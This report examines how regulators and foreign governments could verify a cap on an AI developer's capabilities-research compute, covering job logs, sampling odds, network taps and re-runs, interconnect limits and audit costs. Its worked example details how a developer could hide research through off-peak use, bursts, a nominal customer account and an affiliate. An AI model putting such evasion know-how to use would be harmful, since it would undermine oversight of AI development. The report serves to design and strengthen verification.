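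Reports that cover only models above a compute threshold aren't detailed enough to enforce a research budget. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million accelerator-hours. A developer with a million H100s and a 15 percent cap on research could do 19 times that much research computing in a year, all on models too small to be reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would count even less than the EU study, because it recommends leaving out discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues consider that exclusion a loophole.

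AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Unless those standards cover computing records, the auditors will have no figure to check for the share of computing used for research.

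Newer proposals could eventually fill the gap, but none is law yet. Hashim and colleagues report that California's November proposals include independent monitors inside AI companies. A monitor with the right to read a developer's job records could audit a budget. They also report that the updated FRONTIER Act in Congress adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

### What VCAD would record

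Under VCAD, every piece of work gets an entry with its accelerator-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | User | Contents | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Customer serving | API key or sign-in | Model, tokens, use in training, and text unless the account has zero data retention | None |
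| Internal inference | API key | As for customer serving | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, tokens, and text unless the input has zero data retention | Work it monitors |

In Larsen and Dean's sample database, one training job uses 96,000 GPU-hours, while one customer's session uses 0.4. An auditor could cover most of the training by checking the largest few thousand jobs individually, but would have to group the small customer sessions by account.

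The links are important because research agents may use few accelerator-hours but still start large jobs. In the sample, an internal session uses 45 GPU-hours and a research job uses 12,400. If the session had launched the job, the link would show that the agent's work belongs with the research. Links also help an auditor reassemble a large job that a developer has split into many small ones. But an agent that only suggests an idea or edits a file launches no job, so the auditor has to read its text to find out what it worked on.

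The monitoring entries could provide a second count of customer traffic. In the sample, a classifier reads 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. If classifiers check all customer traffic, the two totals should roughly match, and an account whose traffic no classifier read would be worth investigating.

**Classification.** A mixture of AI and human reviewers then decides which entries are capabilities research. Even a small error rate can matter, because there is much more other work than research. Suppose a developer uses exactly 15 percent of its computing for research and 78 percent for other work, and leaves 7 percent idle. If reviewers mislabel 2 percent of the research and 2 percent of the other work, the report will show 16.3 percent research, and an honest developer will appear to have broken a 15 percent cap. It would make sense for people to check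 the largest entries and a sample of the rest before anyone imposes a penalty.

The developer also has to convert different chips into one unit. Suppose it has 900,000 older accelerators and 100,000 newer ones, and its research uses all of the newer ones and none of the older ones. Research then has 14.3 percent of the total if one new chip counts as 1.5 old ones, and 18.2 percent if it counts as two. Larsen and Dean propose publishing the conversion ratios, which lets outsiders see a change, but the rule should also fix the ratios before the reporting period starts.

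The last step is to estimate idle computing separately, so that work missing from the log isn't counted as idle.

The two-week report would give the shares and conversion ratios, explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. Readers could then tell whether the audit was clean or left disputes unresolved.

The report would also contain the random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects. If a tenth of the computing classified as non-capabilities work were really capabilities research, the sample would include some of it about 96 percent of the time. If the fraction were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent in one report and about 97 percent over six. Dividing a mislabelled project into smaller ones wouldn't change these odds much, because the parts would still use the same total computing. The sample only helps if a reader can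 recognize capabilities research from a description, so the auditor should compare each description with the code.

According to Lifland, a third-party auditor must establish that the computing it can see matches the claimed split, and that there is no computing it can't see. A more detailed log helps with the first, but the second requires a count of the accelerators and evidence that the log is complete.

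Larsen and Dean doubt that this basic version would work in a slowdown, when executives might lie or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. The proposal's diagram marks seven kinds of attack, five of them at the stage where the company logs its work. The other two, outside computing and misclassified research, could go undetected even if the log were accurate to the second.

### One developer with all four gaps

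Take a developer with one million identical accelerators, which provide 336 million accelerator-hours in two weeks. A 15 percent cap allows 50.4 million of these for capabilities research. The developer openly assigns 120,000 accelerators to research, which is comfortably within the cap. But it also has four other sources of research:

| Research | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours in two weeks | Share of developer's total |
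|---|---|---|---|
| Openly assigned | 120,000, all the time | 40.3 million | 12.0% |
| Off-peak | 100,000 from customer serving, six hours a night | 8.4 million | 2.5% |
| Burst | 175,000 more, for two days | 8.4 million | 2.5% |
| Nominal customer account | The equivalent of 20,000, all the time | 6.7 million | 2.0% |
| Affiliate | 30,000 of its own, all the time | 10.1 million | 3.0% |
| Total | | 73.9 million | 22.0% |

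The account belongs to a contractor that makes training data to order. The affiliate's accelerators are in addition to the million. They count as research but are excluded from the total used to calculate the cap. The burst happens once in a 13-week quarter, and everything else continues throughout the quarter.

Four kinds of record would show the following:

| Gap | Snapshot at noon on the quarter's last day | Quarterly total | Two-week total by account | Job-level log |
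|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak research | Missed | Included | Included | Shown, with the hours |
| Burst | Missed | Included, but adds only 0.4 points | Included, as an unusually high two weeks | Shown, with the dates |
| Nominal customer account | Looks like customer serving | Looks like customer serving | Looks like a large customer | Shown, if the auditor traces its data to a research job |
| Affiliate | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless its data leave a trace |
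| Research share | 12.0% | 14.9% | 17.0% | 19.0% |

The snapshot assumes that the burst is over by the last day. The last two columns describe the two weeks with the burst. In the other weeks, the account totals would show 14.5 percent. The quarterly total is just under the cap, even though it includes every accelerator-hour that the developer recorded as research. The true quarterly figure, which also counts the nominal account and the affiliate, is 19.9 percent.

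The two-week total by account makes the contractor easier to find, because its 6.7 million accelerator-hours appear on one line. But that line looks the same as a bank's until an auditor asks for the contract. Invoices may also help. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that buys services from another provider may not know how much computing it used, while the cost is clear and auditable. The contractor's fee should therefore appear in the developer's accounts even if its accelerator-hours are reported in the wrong category.

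The job-level log also lets the auditor trace the data. When the developer trains on the contractor's dataset, that job's log entry names the dataset, and the auditor can ask who made it. This works even if the contractor's account has zero data retention, because the evidence comes from the developer's own training job. It also works if the developer waits six months to use the data, as long as the developer keeps the earlier entries.

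The same question could lead the auditor to the affiliate. If a research job uses a dataset, code or weights that no logged job produced, they may have come from the affiliate. But they could also have been downloaded for free or made before the log began. And an affiliate that passes on only an idea, such as a better setting for a training run, may leave no file to trace. The auditor therefore needs the affiliate's own total to get from 19 to 22 percent reliably.

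### What a 6 percent error would mean

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stronger audit could hold the error to about 6 percent, but they don't say in their summary what this is a percentage of. The more natural reading is percentage points of total computing, since the shares in the disclosure and the cap as elifland and romeo define it are all percentages of total computing. It could also mean 6 percent of the reported research figure, which would make the audit far more accurate.

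| | 6 points of total computing | 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true share if the report shows 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Possible excess in the example, per two weeks | 20.2 million accelerator-hours | 3.0 million accelerator-hours |
| Highest report that still guarantees a true share of 15% or less | 9% | 14.1% |
| Highest true share if the report shows 5% | 11% | 5.3% |

On the first reading, a developer that appears to be exactly at a 15 percent cap could be doing 40 percent more research than the cap allows. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, its software would progress about 16 percent faster than at the cap if its research labour stayed the same, and 40 percent faster if labour grew in proportion. The cap would still slow a company that had been spending 66 percent on research. But the 5 percent left for capabilities research in the AI Futures Project's August example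 could not be enforced, because a developer that reported no such research might still exceed it.

The quarterly total in the example would pass an audit with this tolerance, even though it omits the nominal account and the affiliate entirely. It shows 14.9 percent when the true figure is 19.9 percent, an error of five percentage points. On the second reading it would fail badly, because the error is a third of the reported figure.

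It also matters whether the error is random. If honest mistakes go in both directions, they partly cancel out over several reports, and the quarterly figure will be more accurate than any of the two-week ones. Hidden research always makes the reported share too low, so combining more reports doesn't remove the error. A regulator could set the legal limit below the share it wants to allow, but on the first reading it would have to cap the reported share at 9 percent to be sure the true share stayed within 15 percent. That would unfairly restrict an honest developer whose reports were accurate.

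### Where shorter intervals stop helping

To account for off-peak research, reports need to give total accelerator-hours, and the length of the reporting interval hardly matters. In the example, off-peak research adds 2.5 points to the figure whether it is daily, two-week or quarterly. Hourly figures would show that the work happens at night, but a cap on the total doesn't depend on the timing.

For bursts, the right reporting interval depends on the rule. If the cap applies to a quarterly average, an accurate quarterly total is enough to check it, and the burst is legal as long as the average stays below 15 percent. If the rule also limits research on any one day, the auditor needs daily totals. On the two days of the burst, research uses 32 percent of the developer's accelerators, nearly twice the two-week average of 17 percent. Hourly totals would range from 29.5 percent during the day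 to 39.5 percent at night, but the auditor doesn't need them to check a daily limit.

The developer doesn't need to publish daily figures for any of this. The job-level log already contains start and end times, so the auditor can calculate the share over any interval and publish only whether the developer stayed within the limit. Publishing daily figures would reveal to competitors when a big training run began and add little to what the public knows about compliance.

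Shorter reporting intervals don't help expose the nominal customer account, because its label is wrong however short the interval is. The auditor can't investigate every account, but it could extend Larsen and Dean's random sample from research projects to customers. If recorded customer serving made up 60 percent of all computing in the example, the contractor would account for a thirtieth of that serving. A sample of 30 accounts, drawn in proportion to computing, would include the contractor about 64 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 would include it about 97 percent of the time. Since most of the sampled accounts would belong to real customers, the auditor should check contracts and invoices first and ask for text only if those leave doubt.

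The affiliate can give even less detail about time. One quarterly figure from it would add the missing three points, which extra logging by the developer cannot do. The report should therefore list the companies it covers, and the auditor should compare that list with ownership records and research contracts.

Reports would need different details under a deployment lag, which Elifland and romeo also discuss. A lag lets a developer use only models of at least a certain age for its research, so an auditor has to know which model each research agent used and when the developer finished training it. The log's model field would show which model was used, but even a perfect total of accelerator-hours would show neither fact. One short session with a forbidden model would break the rule, even if it used far too little compute to affect a 15 percent cap.

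An auditor can also start with coarse records and ask for finer ones if something looks wrong. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post about verification between parties that don't trust each other, recommends agreeing in advance on escalating levels of disclosure that end with attributing the problem to either technical error or malice. It also recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like. For a research budget, the auditor might go from a two-week total to the accounts behind it, then to particular jobs, and only then to anyone's text. The developer would have to keep all these records from the start, because the auditor may need details from before any suspicion arose.

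## How could an outside auditor or a foreign government check the reports?

An auditor has to establish that the developer's log covers the work of every accelerator and that each entry gives the right purpose. Technical tools are much better at checking the first, because computing leaves physical traces. Accelerators take up racks, draw power and send their results out through cables. An auditor can also repeat a computation to see whether it gives the declared output, but the purpose of the work leaves no physical trace.

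The contractor in the earlier example makes training data on the equivalent of 20,000 of the developer's accelerators. Good technical tools could confirm that the developer ran the declared model on the declared text for the declared number of hours, but 2 percent of the developer's computing would still be in the wrong category.

### Counting the accelerators

The auditor first needs a count of accelerators that doesn't come from the log. For a domestic company, suppliers' invoices, data center leases and power bills can provide one, and visits can confirm it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check chips sold abroad by comparing the serial numbers of a random sample with an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly, and would reserve it for high-risk cases.

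Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs, because matching serial numbers isn't enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the men used non-working replicas in place of the missing servers.

Remote signals could replace some visits. An advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key, so it can prove its identity when it answers a signal from a known server, and the delay roughly indicates its distance. Nvidia is developing a system of this kind, which would help show where a chip is but not what it is doing. The chip's own activity readings are weak evidence of what it is doing. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that GPUs provide few readings an outsider can trust, and that a capable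 owner can modify them.

### Capturing traffic and re-running samples

Several designs therefore start with the network, since the results of any useful work have to leave the data center. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It works as follows:

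1. A network tap, a device on the cables that connect a group of accelerators to the outside, copies all the traffic.
2. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the traffic.
3. The auditor receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
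4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the traffic behind them.
5. Computers in a sealed environment at the developer's site check that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the declared model again on the same input and compare the output.
6. Only the verdict leaves the sealed environment.

The third step commits the developer to its records in advance, so it can't rewrite a job's history when the auditor asks about it. The new version wouldn't match the old hash. If the developer can't produce the traffic, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault, and the auditor has to find out which.

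Random sampling keeps the number of re-runs small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 1 percent are false. Getting the same chance when only 0.1 percent are false takes 3,000 checks. A data center with a million accelerators needs no more checks than one with a thousand. For a research budget, though, the auditor should sample records in proportion to their accelerator-hours, because if every record were equally likely to be picked, the sample would almost never include a large training job.

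Re-runs also have to reproduce the original output. Accelerators round as they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya would have the developer record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment during inference.

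Training is harder to re-run than inference. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one commenter agreed that inference can feasibly be re-run exactly but objected that each training step depends on the state left by the step before. An auditor can't simply repeat a step from the middle. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That would leave a large gap in checking a research budget, because many experiments consist of training small models.

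Matching samples show that the declared work took place. To rule out other work, the auditor has to compare the declared work with the accelerators' capacity. If a rack can produce 100 million tokens an hour and the log accounts for 80 million, a fifth of its capacity is unexplained. Much of that may be idle time, which the auditor would have to confirm separately, for example with power readings.

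### Fingerprinting a whole cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in detail. Its gateway sits between the point where outside encryption ends and the data center's internal network, and everything entering or leaving has to pass through it. The gateway hashes the contents, overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender could otherwise fill in freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. These steps are meant to keep packets from carrying anything beyond their declared contents.

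The developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other's electronics. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibers, so the developer can see exactly what the auditor receives, and both can check the hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers to overwrite part of a packet, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

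Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second. The team estimates that a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, all serving customers, would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as fast. Commercial network devices already process traffic at up to 400 gigabits per second, so several in parallel could probably keep up. Nobody has tested whether the whole system would withstand a determined opponent.

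The overhead looks small. The data center in the estimate produces 200 million tokens a second, and the usual format for sending them one at a time takes about 200 bytes per token. Storing a year's output would take 1,260 petabytes of hard disks, costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. This estimate is deliberately high, and compression or a more compact format would greatly reduce it, but it doesn't include the gateways or the computers for the re-runs. Holding packets for the fixed schedule would add perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds to each answer.

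The main technical weakness is that re-runs don't always match exactly. Current methods leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, which could add up to 40 megabits per second across 200,000 busy GPUs. Exactly reproducible inference would remove most of this unexplained data. Cankaya and colleagues also note that hidden work might need to send out very little data, so they recommend separate checks on how busy the accelerators are.

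The paper does not address whether the declared work is allowed or whether the developer has other data centers, and a research budget depends on both answers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that also limits how much output can go unexplained. It checks whether a permitted computation could have produced a randomly chosen output, so it too works best when a rule permits or forbids particular computations.

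These systems are at an early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source test project, the engineering firm Amodo Design reviewed the work the tap-and-re-run approach still needs. Amodo graded four workstreams as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

### Limiting network speed

A simpler method is to limit the speed of connections between machines, since large training runs need fast connections and inference doesn't. Scher (2025) singled out these limits for closer study. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working prototype under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher and published it in July 2026 in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

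One test used two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A small program on each machine measured the traffic every 15 seconds, and an alarm went off if the traffic stayed too high.

| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Training two language models | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
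| Generating short videos | Under 1 megabyte per second, with long gaps |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second allowed all three kinds of inference and made the training impractically slow. It also caught a training method designed to send much less data. The main false alarm came from loading a model onto the machines, which briefly exceeds the limit. An auditor could allow for that because it happens rarely and the data flow in one direction.

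Sarbakysh and Moskvin think that a small engineering team could install such monitors within a couple of weeks, without buying new equipment. But four GPUs are far fewer than a real data center has. They estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running a large DeepSeek model would need about 1.4 megabytes per second for inference, so the limit would have to be somewhat higher there. The prototype's software also runs on the developer's own machines, where the developer controls the readings, so a rival government would want separate hardware.

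The bigger problem for a research budget is that the method can't tell research agents from customers' agents. Both receive and return text, so their traffic looks the same. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the method can't even distinguish inference on two different models. It may also miss reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, and it doesn't cover experiments small enough to fit inside one group of accelerators.

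Re-running sessions doesn't solve this either, because a research agent's session will reproduce just as well as a bank's customer service session. *Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* raises a similar concern about an international pause on training. Even if states could prove that their GPUs ran only an approved model, they might use that model to produce good training data. A research budget would count that work as capabilities research.

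Speed limits could still be useful on clusters that a developer has moved from research to customer service without removing their fast networks. Someone would have to lift the limit before starting a large training run there, and the auditor would know it had been lifted.

### Evidence of purpose

Developers don't yet have good records of what their computing is used for. One estimate is that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety, but Gan notes that this figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would have to check such labels against other evidence.

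Financial auditors often write directly to a company's customers to confirm what its books show. An auditor of computing could ask a random sample of the developer's customers how much computing they used, who receives the results and whether the developer pays them for anything. If a customer were actually a contractor doing research for the developer, its answers would reveal this unless it lied. A second company would then be liable for the lie, and more people would know about it.

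Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that compare cloud companies' allocation logs with their billing records and usage figures for large customers. They rate this as moderately effective. They expect less from checking whether a customer's use fits its line of business, because a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of computing. For a research budget, the auditor should check payments in both directions between the developer and its customers. If a customer buys $10 million of inference and the developer pays it $12 million for data, the auditor should read the data contract first.

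**Random reviews of jobs.** *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditors who can see code changes, experiments and the allocation of research compute, and who choose which work to examine. They would check whether the company's staff still understand the research that AI produces. These reviews could also help auditors check whether jobs are classified correctly, because a researcher who explains how an experiment works will usually have to explain what it is for. Auditors in that proposal may pick work because it is important or new, so they would also need a random sample to estimate research's share of computing.

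Cankaya suggests that AI models could read sampled jobs inside the sealed environment and report only a verdict. They could cover far more text than human reviewers, but commenters on his draft worry about false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 10,000 large accounts serve its own research. A model that catches nine of them and flags 1 percent of the others will flag about 109 accounts, about 100 of them wrongly. This many false alarms would be manageable if a flag led to a request for a contract, but not if it led to a fine.

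Interviews with staff are useful because hiding a large project takes many people. Someone schedules the jobs, someone approves the invoices, and researchers use the results. An auditor can interview them separately and compare their answers with the log.

Whistleblowers can reveal things an auditor wouldn't know to ask about, such as a second set of records or an undeclared affiliate. But the law may not protect them. California's SB 53 mainly covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules computing jobs might not qualify. Employees would be in a stronger position if a listed company reported a false figure in its securities filings. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases.

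### Accounts that nobody can read

Zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep a customer's text, conflicts with sampled re-runs. The design by Cankaya and colleagues requires the developer to store all the data it hashes. If the developer deletes the text, the auditor has the hash but nothing to run again. The auditor could still estimate how much computing the account used, but couldn't tell what it was for.

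If customers keep their own text, an auditor could ask them for a sample. If the gateway hashed each customer's traffic separately at the time, the auditor could use the hash to check that the customer had handed over the original. A few requests could also be re-run in the sealed environment immediately, before the developer deletes them. Some customers would probably think either check broke the developer's promises to them.

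With private inference, even the company that runs the server can't read the text, because it stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the server. The hardware may be able to certify which model and software it ran, but the certificate would be the same whether the user was a hospital or a research agent.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help an auditor check what computation was done, but not what it was for. They let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the text or the weights, but they take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take about 670 GPU-hours, which is feasible, although frontier models are much larger. Cankaya has since written that he underestimated how soon such proofs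 could be practical. Somebody still has to keep the text until the proof is finished, and an auditor who can't read the text can't tell from the proof who benefits from the answer.

### A domestic auditor and a rival state

A domestic auditor can use legal powers to demand contracts and bank records, question staff under threat of prosecution, and compare the developer's account with those of its suppliers. A rival state has none of these powers, and it has to consider that the other government may be helping the developer cheat.

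| What the checker needs to know | Domestic auditor | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Invoices, power bills, visits at any time | Agreed inspections, plus intelligence about undeclared sites |
| What they computed | The developer's own logs, with penalties for false entries | Captured traffic and re-runs on equipment it trusts |
| Purpose of the work | Contracts, payments, interviews, whistleblowers | Mainly the text of sampled jobs |
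| What discourages cheating | Fines, lawsuits, prison | The collapse of the agreement |

Cankaya's draft assumes the hardest case for a foreign government, in which the government being inspected and all its companies work together to hide violations. The inspecting government may also use the inspections to steal model weights and code. He would therefore put at least three separate computers in the sealed environment, one trusted by each side and one trusted by a third party, and release a verdict only if all the computers agree. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor the site.

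A rival government can't rely on much of the evidence about what the chips are used for. The government being checked can tell its banks and companies how to answer inquiries, and employees who talk to foreign inspectors may be charged with treason. The rival must therefore rely mostly on technical evidence, which shows the least about purpose. This is a good reason for international proposals to limit the scale of training or the choice of models instead of the share of computing used for research.

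The checks can deter cheating without catching every violation, provided the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain. A state that wants to keep an agreement alive has a lot to lose from one confirmed violation. A domestic developer may have much less to lose. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, even certain detection would hardly matter to it, so the legal powers in the first column are useful only if the penalties are large.

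For both kinds of auditor, a failed re-run may be due to cheating, a hardware error or a mistake in the auditor's software. A domestic auditor can ask for more records and wait for an explanation. Between rivals, a false accusation could end the agreement, but routinely excusing mismatches would help a cheater hide violations. Rivals therefore have a greater need to agree in advance on the steps of an investigation.

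International checks might have to last a long time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. During that period, inspectors could re-examine stored records of old traffic as their software improved, so a cheater would have to guess what later software might find.

*Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* questions whether states need these verification methods at all. They could instead put the GPUs in a data center in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician jointly set up each one to run an agreed model. That might work for a pause in which everyone runs a few approved models, but not for a research budget, which lets the developer keep doing some research in secret.

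### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya argues that verifying only totals, such as the shares of computing used for training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert AI development. Totals show little about whether anyone has broken the rules he has in mind, which include a list of approved models and a ban on certain uses. He wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model.

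A research budget is different because the rule itself limits the total computing used for research. The split between training and inference is a poor substitute for that total. Suppose two developers both use 40 percent of their computing for training and 60 percent for inference. If the first uses all its inference for customers and the second uses half for research agents, research takes up 40 percent of computing at the first and 70 percent at the second. Network-speed limits would give the same reading for both.

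There is a good case for starting with totals of computing use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says companies probably track their computing closely already, since they need the figures to control costs and plan new capacity. It proposes separate totals for the main stages of training, experiments, internal inference and outside use. A shift from outside use to internal inference could suggest that AI is doing more of the research, and not just that the company is growing. The paper rates this proposal as moderately to highly feasible and says the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories.

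The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise includes the amount and allocation of computing in what states could verify now or soon. One commenter on Cankaya's draft suggests starting with measurements that cloud companies already collect, and using them to classify work as training, inference or "potentially training". Inspectors could use the "potentially training" label to decide where to inspect, though it would not prove that training had taken place.

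The developer can start reporting totals before anyone builds a gateway, and a domestic auditor can immediately compare them with invoices and power bills. The developer could also give the auditor a hash of its job log every day from the start. The hashes would stop anyone from secretly changing an entry after the auditor had asked about it, but they wouldn't prove that the log was complete or its labels correct.

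## What would detailed reporting cost, and would another kind of limit cost less?

No AI developer has yet gone through a full audit of its computing, so nobody has measured what one would cost, but other industries keep similar records and know what those cost. If the developer with one million accelerators from the earlier example pays $1.50 an hour for each, its computing costs about $13 billion a year, and 1 percent of that is about $130 million.

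### Records and auditors

Log entries are cheap to store. If the developer handles 10 billion requests a day and each entry takes 500 bytes, a year of entries fills about 1,800 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly the list price of cloud storage, that costs less than half a million dollars a year. The engineers who connect every cluster and cloud provider to the log would cost far more, since twenty of them at $500,000 each comes to $10 million.

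Text takes up more space. The traffic estimate by Cankaya and colleagues implies about 2 billion output tokens a second if all one million accelerators served customers. At four bytes per token, 90 days of output would fill about 62,000 terabytes and cost $15 million a year to store. Customers' inputs would add to this, but the total could be lower because text compresses well and part of the fleet does other work.

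Classification is cheap or very expensive, depending on how much text somebody has to read. In Larsen and Dean's uncapped example, misuse classifiers take 4 percent of compute and customer serving takes 19 percent, so checking uses about a fifth as much compute as serving. If internal inference took 20 percent of compute and classifiers read all of it just as thoroughly to determine its purpose, they would use about 4 percent of the developer's compute, worth roughly $550 million a year. Reading a random 1 percent would cost about $5.5 million a year. The example percentages aren't measurements, but they suggest that auditors should rely on code, dataset names and job owners where they can, and read only samples of transcripts.

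Suppose audit staff spend an hour on each of the 3,000 largest jobs and 10 hours on each of 100 sampled customer accounts for each two-week report. That comes to 104,000 hours a year, or about 58 full-time people.

| Part | Estimated cost per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | $10 million | 20 engineers |
| Text | $15 million | 90 days of output, uncompressed |
| AI classification | $5.5 million | 1% sample of internal inference |
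| Audit staff | $21 million | 104,000 hours at $200 |
| Security of the records | $10 million | 20 specialists |
| Total | About $60 million | 0.5% of computing costs |

Every figure in the table is an estimate, and the one for security is little more than a guess. Older reporting duties offer a check, but only by analogy:

| Existing duty | Its cost | Cost for an AI developer, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
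| Audits of financial controls at US listed companies | $4.36 million in the first year, at companies with average revenue of $5 billion | $28 million, at the same share of Anthropic's revenue |
| Daily liquidity reports by the largest US banks | About 220 staff hours per report, by the Federal Reserve's estimate | $11 million, at $200 an hour |
| A log of every order in US stocks and options | About $250 million a year for the whole market | Less than $250 million, since the log would be much smaller |

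Congress required audits of companies' financial controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had expected each company to spend about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, the average cost was $4.36 million. In 2007 regulators told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest areas, and the SEC later found that the average cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. An auditor of computing could save money in the same way by starting with the largest jobs.

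The market log, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, most resembles a log of AI jobs. It costs about five times what the SEC expected when approving it in 2016, not counting brokers' own reporting costs. If reporting AI jobs also costs five times the $60 million estimate, it would cost $300 million a year, or 2.3 percent of the developer's computing costs.

Small developers would pay proportionally more, because much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. A developer with 10,000 accelerators spends about $130 million a year on computing, so a $5 million audit would add almost 4 percent to that bill. A rule could exempt small developers, but it would then need to count affiliates below the threshold towards their parent's total.

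Audit staff for five large developers would cost $105 million at the rate in the table. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year for all its work. Developers would therefore probably hire and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do, which would give the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress dealt with this problem by creating a separate board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by fees on listed companies.

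### Privacy, trade secrets and the security of the records

Losing customers could cost more than the audit itself. Suppose 30 percent of customer serving has zero data retention, and one in 20 of those customers leaves because an auditor might read its text. A company with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would lose about $490 million a year, eight times the estimated cost of reporting. Nobody knows how many customers would leave, but the possible loss is a strong reason for auditors to read customers' text last.

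The original plan for the market log required brokers to report their customers' names, addresses and birth years to a central database. In February 2025 the SEC dropped this requirement for individuals, since its investigators could get the details from a broker when they needed them. The log of a developer's computing could similarly hold an account number instead of the customer's identity, which the developer would disclose only when an auditor had a reason to ask for it.

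A research log is more sensitive than a list of trades because it names code and datasets and links each experiment to the jobs before and after it. Anyone who copied it would learn a lot about the developer's research. If that helped a rival of the same size do its research 10 percent more efficiently, and the rival spent 66 percent of its compute on research, the theft would be worth about $870 million of compute a year. Parrack writes that AI companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state, and a second copy at an audit firm would give such a state another target. It would be safer for auditors to work on the developer's own systems and take out only totals and findings.

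Auditors also remember the secrets they learn, which is a particular concern if one firm audits several competitors. US law already restricts auditors from taking senior finance jobs at companies they have just audited. A similar waiting period could apply to research jobs at rival AI companies, though it would make qualified auditors harder to hire.

### Separate chips for customers and research

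A developer could avoid much of the sorting by keeping separate sets of accelerators for customers and for research. The auditor would mainly have to count the two sets and check that no research runs on the customer set.

Random variation in demand makes two separate pools of chips slightly less efficient than one. If jobs arrive independently and each occupies one chip, the number of busy chips typically varies by about the square root of its average. For a pool that averages 10,000 busy chips, the typical variation is 100. A developer that wants to cover three times that variation needs 300 spare chips in each pool, or 600 in all. A shared pool would average 20,000 busy chips with a typical variation of 141, so it would need only 424 spare chips. Two pools therefore need about 41 percent more spare chips, but that is only 176 chips, which would cost about $2.3 million a year to rent.

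The square-root rule assumes small, independent jobs. If each job takes 100 chips, the variation is 10 times as large, and separation requires about 1,760 more chips. If demand in both pools rises and falls together, neither pool has spare chips when the other runs short, so separation requires no extra chips.

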